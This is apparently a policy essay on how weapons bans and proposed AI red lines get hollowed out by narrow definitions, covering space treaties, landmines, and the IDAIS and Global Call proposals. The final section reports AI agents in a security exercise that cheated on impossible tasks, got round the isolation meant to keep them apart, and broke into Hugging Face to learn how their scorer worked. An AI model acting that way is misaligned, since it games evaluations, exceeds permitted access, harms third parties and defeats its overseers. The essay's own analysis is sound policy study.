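### The draft treaty on weapons in space

In 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and they revised it in 2014. The draft defines such a weapon as an object in space "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects in space, in the air or on the ground.

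An object counts as "placed" in space if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays somewhere in space permanently. This definition omits a missile that rises from the ground, hits a satellite and falls back, because the missile never enters orbit. It also omits lasers and jammers on the ground. China, the United States, Russia and India have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles.

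A repair satellite with a robotic arm could serve as a weapon by grabbing an enemy satellite and bending its antenna. The draft would not count it as a weapon if its owner built it for repairs. The laser and incendiary protocols have the same problem, because they also depend on declared purpose. The draft also doesn't stop a country from building space weapons and storing them on the ground, ready to launch if it leaves the treaty.

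In 2009, the sponsors responded to the main criticism by pointing out to the Conference on Disarmament that the draft also prohibits the use of force against objects in space, wherever the attack comes from. A state could keep its missiles but could not lawfully fire them at another country's satellite. The sponsors also said states could add a verification protocol later.

This reply is partly convincing. The laser protocol also prohibits use without prohibiting production, and it has worked. Banning the missiles themselves would be difficult too, because an interceptor built to stop a ballistic missile can often reach a satellite, and few countries would give up missile defence. But the 2014 draft would let every army keep building and testing these weapons. It also preserves the right of self-defence, which a government that attacks satellites in wartime will nearly always claim.

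In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call for an end to destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States had proposed the resolution, and China and Russia voted against it. China argued, reasonably, that the United States was giving up only tests it no longer needed. The United States had made almost the same criticism of the Chinese and Russian draft. Each side could see that the other had chosen a definition that let it give up very little.

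### Drafting choices and results

The table includes China's 2022 proposal on autonomous weapons for comparison. The last column shows what governments did afterwards, which depended on the weapon's military value and which countries joined, as well as on the wording.

| Text | Main drafting choice | What it leaves out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Blinding needs to be only one of the weapon's functions | Dazzlers, incidental blinding, production, and probably lasers aimed at optics | The United States cancelled the LCMS; no known use in war; China kept lasers said to be for use against optics |
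| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | "Primarily designed" to burn | White phosphorus smoke shells and other multipurpose munitions | Decades of dispute and no amendment |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Wide ban, with five cumulative conditions on the main exception | A few sensor-fused munitions | Parties had to destroy nearly all their cluster munitions; China, Russia and the United States stayed out |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Everything toxic, except for permitted purposes | Industrial, medical and other listed uses | The ban reached chlorine and Novichoks without naming them; members had to clarify "law enforcement" |
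| Draft space treaty, 2008 and 2014 | Covers only weapons placed in space | Ground-launched missiles, ground-based lasers and jammers, and weapons stored on Earth | No treaty |
| China's proposal on autonomous weapons, 2022 | Five cumulative conditions on the ban itself | Every weapon in the coverage test | No treaty |

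## Whether an empty ban is better than none

Suppose that in 2028, when the GGE's new mandate runs out, the chair offers delegates a protocol banning autonomous weapons that meet all five of China's conditions, and no other text has a chance of being adopted. Any delegation could block it. A delegate who wanted a real ban would have to either accept the text and hope to widen it later, or refuse it and perhaps end fourteen years of talks with nothing.

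People who favour accepting an empty ban can cite landmines as a precedent. In May 1996 the CCW produced a weak text on anti-personnel mines, and less than seventeen months later states adopted a total ban.

### How landmine negotiators got rid of "primarily"

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's revised protocol on mines, counts a mine as anti-personnel only if its makers "primarily designed" it to explode when a person touches it or comes near. This has the same weakness as the definition of incendiary weapons. A company could build a mine that either a truck or a pedestrian would set off, say it was mainly for trucks, and avoid the rules on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC opposed the wording for this reason.

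The protocol did prohibit anti-personnel mines with too little metal for standard equipment to detect, and it set standards for recording minefields and for mines that destroy themselves. But it still let armies use many such mines, and more than 40 states already wanted to ban all anti-personnel mines.

In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations, describe what happened next. Canada announced that it would host a meeting of the states that wanted a ban. When the meeting ended in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments back to Ottawa to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. This surprised the governments attending, and many people still thought the CCW protocol was the strictest agreement possible.

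Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, copying "primarily" from the protocol. When 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, opinion on the definition was about evenly divided. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines pressed for the word to be removed, and Austria left it out of its second draft, dated 14 March.

Austria took the replacement for "primarily" from statements made when states adopted the weak protocol. Germany and more than 20 other delegations had said they understood the word to mean that an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device did not count as an anti-personnel mine. Such a device sets off the mine if somebody tampers with it. Austria's draft deleted "primarily" and wrote in that specific exemption, which covered what these governments had said they wanted to protect without letting manufacturers claim an exemption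 for any mine they liked.

China also gave "primarily" this limited meaning when it joined the amended protocol in November 1998, according to the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it had accepted in writing a reading of the word that closed the loophole.

The new definition still left room for dispute, because some anti-handling devices might be so sensitive that an innocent touch would set them off. Several states maintained that a mine with such a device counts as an anti-personnel mine. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* records that the campaign kept raising the issue of the treaty's definitions after the negotiations ended.

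### Whether the weak protocol helped

Nobody amended the weak 1996 definition, which still contains "primarily". The stronger definition is in a separate treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. Only governments that had already endorsed a ban could vote.

The drafters took some useful wording from the weak protocol, including most of their definitions of "mine", "transfer" and "anti-handling device". But the protocol also hindered them. Austria began by copying its faulty definition, and in June 1997 Sweden and the United Kingdom worried that the new definition differed from the one they had accepted a year earlier.

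Maslen and Herby describe "widespread dismay" when the CCW conference closed with a weak protocol, and write that Canada acted to keep up momentum that might otherwise have slackened. But the dismay was about the failure to agree on something stronger, and people would probably have been just as dismayed if the conference had produced no text at all. The weak protocol was probably not necessary for the strong treaty. It mattered less than the dozens of governments that already wanted a ban and the one that was willing to set a deadline.

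The protocol has been more useful for binding countries that rejected the stronger Mine Ban Treaty. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States are all parties to the protocol, and none of them has joined the treaty. Maslen and Herby call the protocol the "absolute minimum norm" for states that still use anti-personnel mines. It can also still bind states that leave the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 but remained parties to the protocol. This is a good argument for accepting a weak text alongside a strong one, provided the weak text has some content.

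The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, are also evidence for refusing to weaken a text. The United States wanted exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines in systems that also contain anti-tank weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, other participants firmly rejected any significant change. The United States did not join the treaty, which 121 governments signed that December.

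Australia asked the same conference to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The delegates declined, partly because they believed no such mine existed or was under development. A ban on a weapon that nobody has or wants does very little, but exempting a weapon nobody has can create a loophole, because it gives companies a reason to design one that qualifies.

### Holding a state to its words

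A narrow ban might also help critics by giving them a public promise to quote. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) examines a case in which this seems to have worked. In 1998, the European Union opened membership talks with five Central and Eastern European countries, although most of its members had reasons to delay. The poorer members, for example, would have to share farm and regional funds with the newcomers. The applicants had little bargaining power, since most did roughly 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU but accounted for only a small part of its trade.

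But the EU had always justified itself as a community of Europe's liberal democracies. The applicants and their supporters pointed out that excluding new democracies contradicted this. Members that disliked enlargement could not openly oppose it without damaging their credibility, so they fell silent. Schimmelfennig calls them "rhetorically entrapped". He does not think anyone persuaded them, and he concedes he has no direct evidence of what they were thinking.

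On his account, entrapment works only on a government that has endorsed a standard and cares about its reputation among others who share it. The standard must also be clear enough that the government can't easily reinterpret it.

China endorsed a ban in 2018, but the CCW's members share much less of a common identity than the EU's do. China's support for a ban also didn't stop it from abstaining on the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2025. The greater problem is that China has clearly said a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, so it can oppose a wider ban without contradicting itself.

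China's broader statements are more useful to a critic than its definition. In 2021 it said that weapon systems must be under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. A delegate could reasonably ask why China would not prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can suspend. If negotiators accept a narrow ban, they should try to get a broad principle into its preamble, so that critics can quote it when they ask for a broader ban.

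Even then, they should not expect opponents to change their minds. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, on recent EU debates about Ukraine and its neighbours, finds that the rhetorical trap "does not convert sceptics" but deepens commitment among people who already leaned towards enlargement. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the trap would probably work better on hesitant governments than on hostile ones.

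### Why perfect compliance may mean very little

Refusing an empty ban looks more attractive when one asks what its parties would have to do differently. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars who had noticed that states obey most treaties with little threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much.

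They compare this to a school board that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent and finds that they still make very few mistakes. A board member might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a model of two countries that each start with 100 per cent tariffs. The more they agree to cut, the more each can gain by cheating while the other complies. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If governments won't punish cheating, they can keep only shallow agreements.

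Their real examples include SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement that allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. They also point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

A ban with China's five conditions would require states to give up almost nothing, because no weapon in the coverage test meets them and no known programme aims to build one that does. Every party would comply from the first day, so a researcher who counted violations might judge the ban a success. In Vienna in 1997, the ICRC argued that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans even though those bans had no verification provisions, but that record is encouraging only if the bans required states to give something up.

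Downs and colleagues don't claim that shallow treaties do harm, and some shallow treaties become deeper over time. States tightened the Montreal Protocol until it phased out nearly all CFCs, helped by a rule that lets a qualified majority adjust the limits if consensus fails.

A narrow ban could also do harm by suggesting that whatever it omits is lawful. Governments take such implications seriously. Austria's first landmine draft prohibited mines because "they are deemed to be excessively injurious", and Austria removed the phrase after complaints that it made past use sound illegal. Negotiators can guard against the suggestion that omitted weapons are lawful by adding a sentence that preserves existing law. This would settle the legal point, but ministers could still tell voters that they had banned killer robots.

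A weak agreement might also use up political attention, though the evidence is mixed. Governments resumed talks on landmines within months of the 1996 protocol, but they have never corrected the definition of incendiary weapons they adopted in 1980.

### Empty promises on human rights

The best-known statistical evidence that empty commitments do harm comes from research on human rights treaties. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) covers 153 states between 1976 and 1999. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui counted how many of six major UN human rights treaties each state had ratified and rated its repression each year on a five-point scale, mainly using US State Department reports. They used ordered probit, a statistical method for ranked outcomes, to estimate how ratification related to repression after controlling for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past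 repression.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that states that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive. They suggest that ratifying gives governments legitimacy, which makes it harder for others to put pressure on them, and that the treaties have no means of enforcement. But states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to be less repressive, which they attribute to activists using the treaties' principles to shame governments, including those that never meant to comply. They call this combination the "paradox of empty promises".

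The first result is fragile. The estimated effect of each extra treaty was −0.069, where a negative number means worse treatment of citizens. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the estimate fell to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. The result for non-governmental organisations remained significant. They also say they cannot tell whether ratification made repression worse or merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more repressive.

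It would be wrong to cite the 2005 study as proof that weak treaties backfire, because later research has raised doubts about how respect for human rights is measured. Fariss (2017) argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that the organisations that monitor human rights have changed what they expect of governments over time, which has hidden real improvements. After correcting for this, he finds that ratification goes with more respect for human rights. *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (Arnon, Haschke and Park, 2023) considers bias that may arise both when organisations compile their reports and when researchers turn the reports into scores.

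A hollow prohibition also looks worse when compared with human rights treaties. The Convention against Torture demands a great deal on paper, so when a government that has ratified it tortures a prisoner, activists can say that the government has broken its promise. A government that had ratified a ban based on China's five conditions could use almost any autonomous weapon without breaking its promise. It would still get credit for ratifying, but activists would have no violation to expose.

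### When to accept and when to refuse

A negotiator should usually accept a text that has some content, even if it is narrow, and keep asking for more. The laser ban stopped an American weapon that was close to full production, and the 1996 mines protocol still sets rules for countries that would accept nothing stronger. An empty text is valuable only for what it might become, which depends on four things.

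| Condition | Favours accepting | Favours refusing | Can a negotiator check before signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | A large majority can widen the ban | Any one party can block a change | Yes, by reading the amendment rules |
| Campaign | Governments and campaigners have plans to keep pressing | Most supporters would treat the text as the end of the matter | Partly |
| Rival forum | Talks on a stronger treaty can continue elsewhere | States offer the text in exchange for ending those talks | Mostly |
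| Technology | New systems are becoming more likely to meet the definition | New systems are moving away from it, or will be in wide use before the first review | The direction, often; the speed, rarely |

A promise to review the text does little good without a way to change it, and any party to the CCW could veto a wider definition at every review.

A campaign's strength is easier to measure before signing than after. In 1996 a negotiator could have counted the governments that publicly supported a total ban on mines, but nobody could have known whether they would stay committed once they had a weaker text. The best available sign that they will is a specific plan, such as Canada's decision to host a meeting that same year.

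A rival forum makes it safer either to accept an empty ban or to refuse it, because a negotiator can still pursue a stronger treaty there. Many governments joined both landmine agreements, so a negotiator doesn't have to choose between a weak agreement and a stronger one unless other states insist on it.

Rapid changes in technology make the decision on autonomous weapons harder than the one on landmines. The basic design of a mine had changed little in decades, so negotiators lost little by waiting another year. With autonomous weapons, there is reason to agree on something before armies depend on them. But agreeing early on a narrow ban helps only if its definition will cover more of the new weapons as they develop. China's five conditions are covering fewer of them, because weapons are getting better at telling targets apart.

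The delegate in 2028 should therefore refuse the five-condition text as it stands. The CCW's consensus rule would make it very hard to widen later, and the 163 countries that voted for negotiations in October 2026 could hold them elsewhere. Before blocking the text, the delegate should propose dropping two of the conditions, evolution and indiscriminate killing. The ban would then cover at least one of the eight weapons in the coverage test, and perhaps as many as five. Countries that own those weapons might well object, but their objections would at least show that the ban now restricted something.

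## How a state could endorse an AI red line and empty it

Most of the AI red lines now under discussion appear in two documents, one written by scientists in 2024 and the other published by campaigners in 2025. No government has accepted either as binding, so states would still have to define most of the terms. A state that wanted credit for endorsing a red line without being constrained by it could define those terms so narrowly that the line prohibited almost nothing.

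### What the two proposals would forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 people signed the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award for computing, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The scientists also presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

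IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. No AI system should:

- be capable of copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance";
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
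- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The last four all contain words a government could stretch. If an employee types "find a way in" and an AI breaks into a bank, a lawyer could argue that it didn't act autonomously. A large bank might not call a million-dollar loss serious, even though it would ruin a village shop. "Unduly" implies that an AI may seek some power, and "consistently" could excuse one that deceives its testers three times in ten.

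The red line on copying is stronger. It allows an AI to copy itself only with both human approval and human assistance, so an AI that does so with approval alone breaks the rule. As in the cluster munitions treaty, the extra condition narrows the exception and so widens the ban.

The signatories weren't drafting a treaty, and they called their list non-exhaustive. They also wanted developers to be required to show "convincingly" that their systems would not cross the lines. That requirement would limit the stretching, because a doubtful case would count against the developer, much as a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose.

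Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign they launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

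The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, and it leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also means a government could welcome the idea now and contest every definition later. The talks on autonomous weapons show that such a contest can last ten years. The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Løvold used the same phrase to criticise what the CCW's consensus rule produces.

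One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The organisers say this includes "at minimum" three kinds of attack, one of which is "autonomous full kill-chain attacks against hardened critical infrastructure targets". Listing examples widens the ban, because any one kind is enough. But if negotiators made the kill-chain attack the definition, the ban would leave out an attack on a hospital with poor security, because the hospital isn't "hardened", and any attack in which a person carried out one of the steps.

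In the campaign's first six months, its organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six subjects came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. It is much easier to agree on subjects than on definitions. By early December 2026, governments had not announced the agreement the campaign wanted by the end of the month.

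### Five amendments to one red line

Suppose negotiators start with a simple sentence, "No AI system may break into computer systems without authorisation." Five delegations then propose amendments, each for a respectable reason.

A country with many security companies points out that criminal law already deals with human hackers. It asks to limit the ban to intrusions with no human involvement "at any stage". That phrase is absolute, like "entire" in China's condition on autonomy, so one typed instruction from a person is enough to exempt an intrusion from the ban.

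A delegation that fears runaway AI adds that the ban should cover intrusions nobody can stop. Everyone agrees these would be the worst intrusions, which is also why no company or army would build a system to carry them out.

Another delegation thinks a treaty should deal with disasters, not petty crime, so it asks for the wording "catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure". That wording wouldn't cover an AI that secretly copies ten million medical records, because copying them doesn't damage any infrastructure.

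To protect ordinary security tools, a delegation of engineers proposes that the red line cover only AI systems whose methods go beyond what their developers expected. A developer could then warn customers that its model may invent new kinds of attack, and later say that it had expected all of them.

Finally, a group of government lawyers asks to add "in violation of international law" to keep the treaty consistent with existing rules. Governments disagree about whether international law forbids one state from spying on another's computers, so each could claim that its own intrusions were lawful and therefore not banned.

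The negotiators accept all five amendments and adopt this text:

> The parties shall prohibit unacceptable AI intrusion, meaning any intrusion by an AI system that:
> 1. involves no human at any stage;
> 2. cannot be stopped before it is complete;
> 3. uses methods exceeding its developers' expectations;
> 4. causes catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure; and
> 5. violates international law.

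The amended text would sound very strict to the public, but suppose a company tells its AI agent to finish a market report quickly, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server and copies the customer records. The original sentence forbids this. The intrusion meets at most one of the amended text's conditions, since the agent's method may have surprised its developers. It doesn't meet the others because an employee assigned the task, the company could have shut the agent down, no infrastructure was damaged, and international law mainly binds states, not companies.

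The amended text would also allow a good deal of government hacking. In March 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that the US Department of War wanted AI companies' help with automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, to find flaws it could exploit in a war. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied by calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. An unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's position had described the plan as a response to "what's coming out of China". Each government therefore has a reason to want a rule that binds only the other. The amended text would let both carry out this kind of reconnaissance, because people would choose which grid to explore and the exploration would not break anything.

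China's scheme leaves a gap between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons. Negotiators could also copy that gap by adding a class of "acceptable" AI tools that are always under human control. The agent that robbed the competitor would fit neither that class nor the unacceptable one.

Even the original sentence has a gap, because it doesn't specify who can give the authorisation. If only a computer's owner can, the sentence forbids spying, but if a government can authorise its own intelligence agency, it restrains criminals and careless companies but not states. So a state could endorse the line as written and then empty it by interpreting "authorisation" to include its own.

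### What governments have already endorsed

States have endorsed some AI red lines without defining them. In 2021 all 193 members of the UN agency UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the *Global Call* cites it as an existing red line. Chinese police make heavy use of facial recognition. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't define "mass surveillance", so a government can treat its own cameras as ordinary policing.

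In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrow but probably not empty. It has only one condition and applies to any AI, however simple. It also rules out a machine that a nuclear power might want, one that would retaliate automatically if a first strike killed the country's leaders.

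Still, the statement concerns only the decision. If an early-warning system wrongly reported a missile attack and a president ordered a strike in response, a human would have made the decision. The United States seems to take the distinction between the decision and the systems behind it seriously, since a year later it voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The *Global Call* overstates the promise, which makes it harder to see what the promise leaves out. It lists a ban on handing AI "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" as a principle that the two countries have already agreed on.

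The more recent promise is much less clear. Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, using "SI" ("super intelligence"), the Trump administration's name for AI. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

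These are three different rules, as a few cases show.

| Case | Humans involved in any military decision | No autonomy for major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile by itself | Forbidden, read literally | Allowed | Allowed |
| A commander launches a drone swarm, which chooses its own targets and destroys an airbase | Forbidden | Forbidden if the raid is "major" | Allowed |
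| An AI plans a large air strike, and an officer approves it in five seconds | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An AI launches a large missile strike by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the last case has the same answer under all three, and it is the case armies are least likely to want. Bessent didn't define "major" or "involved". A government could call almost any single attack minor, and it could count a person as involved if they had switched the system on a month earlier.

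China described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". This principle covers all AI, so it is broader than anything Bessent described, but vaguer about what anyone must do. Neither the article nor the longer Chinese-language account mentions an agreement on military decisions. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because governments choose what to include in these accounts, but it means there is no agreed wording yet that anyone can quote to either government. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

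The two governments haven't even agreed on what to call the technology. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that the parties could keep discussing the matter. The governments also announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

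The new name probably matters little at present, since the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. But "superintelligence" has long meant AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a treaty banned certain behaviour by "super intelligence" without defining the term, that one term could empty the ban as fully as all five of China's conditions, because a later government could argue that the ban covered no existing system.

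### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also prohibits "unacceptable" practices. One of its bans applies only if several conditions are all met, but it still covers real practices.

Article 5(1)(a) concerns AI that manipulates people. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission divides the ban into four cumulative conditions:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
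- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a lender's chatbot detects that a customer is desperate and invents a ten-minute deadline to persuade him to take out a loan, and he loses his home because of the loan. This meets all four conditions. If a shop's chatbot uses the same trick to sell somebody €20 headphones, the harm isn't significant and Article 5 doesn't apply, although consumer law might.

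The conditions leave something to ban because a dishonest business might want to do everything they describe. A lender can profit from a loan that ruins its customer, whereas no army benefits from a weapon it can't stop. Most of the conditions can also be met in more than one way. The ban covers selling as well as using, deception as well as subliminal messages, and effects as well as objectives. Covering effects matters most for AI that learns to manipulate people without being told to, because an investigator doesn't have to prove that the company intended the manipulation.

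Lawmakers added some of this breadth during the negotiations. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. Under that text, the lender could have replied that its customer was fully conscious of the false deadline.

The final text still has weaknesses. "Appreciably" and "significant" are matters of judgement, and it is hard to prove that a person would otherwise have decided differently. The act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that manipulated foreign voters through its intelligence service could probably avoid the prohibitions in Article 5.

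A long list of conditions is a reason to examine a ban closely, but it doesn't prove that the ban is empty. A more useful test is whether anyone bound by the ban would want to do what it forbids.

### Where AI differs from weapons

Much of the comparison with autonomous weapons holds, since AI in general also has civilian and military uses and rival governments fear falling behind. But AI red lines differ from weapons bans in ways that create new methods of emptying them and new ways to notice when a state has done so.

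Weapons bans usually concern a kind of object. An AI red line can concern a capability, a behaviour or a use, and the choice changes what it covers. For intrusion, the three versions would be:

- Capability: nobody may release an AI system that is able to break into computers.
- Behaviour: no AI system may break into computers without authorisation.
- Use: nobody may use an AI system to break into computers without authorisation.

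The agent that robbed its owner's competitor would breach the behaviour rule but not clearly the use rule, because nobody used it to commit robbery. A state could therefore endorse the use rule, sound just as firm, and leave out the accidents that worry many scientists most.

The capability version has the opposite fault. Security teams want AI that can find weaknesses in their own networks, and the same ability lets it break into other people's. Bessent has complained that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so a literal ban on the capability would probably cover products that companies now sell. Governments would then face pressure to raise the threshold until the ban covered none of those products.

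Companies, not armies, build most advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company chooses its own threshold and judges its own mitigation, so it can comply without changing anything. OpenAI has a firmer policy for models with critical hacking abilities. It would halt further development, but only until it has specified safeguards that meet its own standard.

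Governments can write stricter rules for companies than they would accept for themselves, as the EU's military exclusion shows. Occasionally a company is stricter than a government. According to the *Global Call*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The refusal gave a red line some force without a treaty, but it bound only one company.

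The greatest advantage for people drafting AI red lines is that they can test AI systems. Nobody can measure whether a weapon has evolved "in a degree exceeding human expectations", but evaluators can have an AI system attack a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. Negotiators can test current models against a proposed threshold before they sign, and they have reason to be suspicious if no model comes near it.

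But whoever designs the test also controls the threshold. A state could insist on a test of dangerous abilities so difficult that every model fails it and is judged safe, or let developers test their own products. The models might also distort the results. IDAIS included deception among its red lines because an AI that can mislead regulators about its abilities could hide that it had crossed the others.

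Better targeting moves weapons further from China's definition, whereas better AI moves systems closer to most capability thresholds. The *Global Call* cites experts whose median forecast was that AI could copy itself and spread across the internet by 2027. A ban on such self-replication might cover no systems when states sign it but many two years later. An early, narrow line is therefore easier to defend for AI than for weapons, provided that AI is likely to develop the capability in question.

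This defence doesn't work for conditions such as "no way for anyone to stop it". An AI that had copied itself to thousands of outside computers might meet that condition without anyone wanting it to. But by then people would already have lost control, and the ban would have done nothing to prevent that.

### Who would want an AI that escapes

States have better reasons to want a real red line on loss of control than on autonomous weapons. A drone that obeys orders gives its owner an advantage, which a country gives up if it accepts a ban. An AI that escapes its developer's control can harm the developer's own country first. It can also cross borders, so even a careful country is exposed to other countries' mistakes.

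The Communist Party's reasons for fearing an unpredictable weapon apply equally to an AI that escapes. Xi raised human control with Trump twice in two months, first in Washington and then in Shenzhen, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Prominent Chinese scientists signed both lists of red lines, and the two governments' incident channel would make little sense if neither expected accidents. All of this suggests that the Chinese government worries about losing control of AI, but the evidence isn't strong, since the scientists don't speak for the government and Xi's remarks don't commit it to anything.

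China's conduct on weapons is the best reason for doubt. China refused to ban a weapon that nobody can stop unless it also met four other conditions, even though such a weapon should have frightened the Party as much as an AI that escapes. Fearing an outcome also doesn't make a government willing to take precautions against it. Every state would like its AI systems to remain under control, but fewer would slow their own companies down to ensure it, especially if they suspected that a rival was not doing the same. A line that forbids only the disaster would require no sacrifice from them, so the test of their commitment is whether they would accept limits that apply earlier, such as a duty to test a model for the ability to escape before releasing it.

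The intrusion red line covers both situations. An AI agent that breaks into a network nobody told it to enter has escaped control, which generally benefits no government. But a government gains a good deal when its intelligence agency orders an AI to break into a rival's power grid. Negotiators can therefore expect China and the United States to agree to more on break-ins that nobody ordered than on those their own agencies order. If one sentence has to cover both, each government's wish to protect its spying is likely to weaken the rule on accidents.

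## Writing an AI red line that covers real systems

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person ordering them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security exercise in which each had to break into a practice program. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked. They reached private records before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

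The five-condition ban on "unacceptable AI intrusion" would not cover this attack. People launched the exercise, and Hugging Face was able to stop the agents, so the attack does not meet at least two of the conditions. A drafter can fix the ban in eight steps.

### 1. Name the harm and the acts covered

The drafter should first state the harm in a sentence that a victim would recognise. For intrusion, the harm might be that people lose control over who can use their computers or read what is on them. The hollow text covered only damage to infrastructure, so it left out stolen data.

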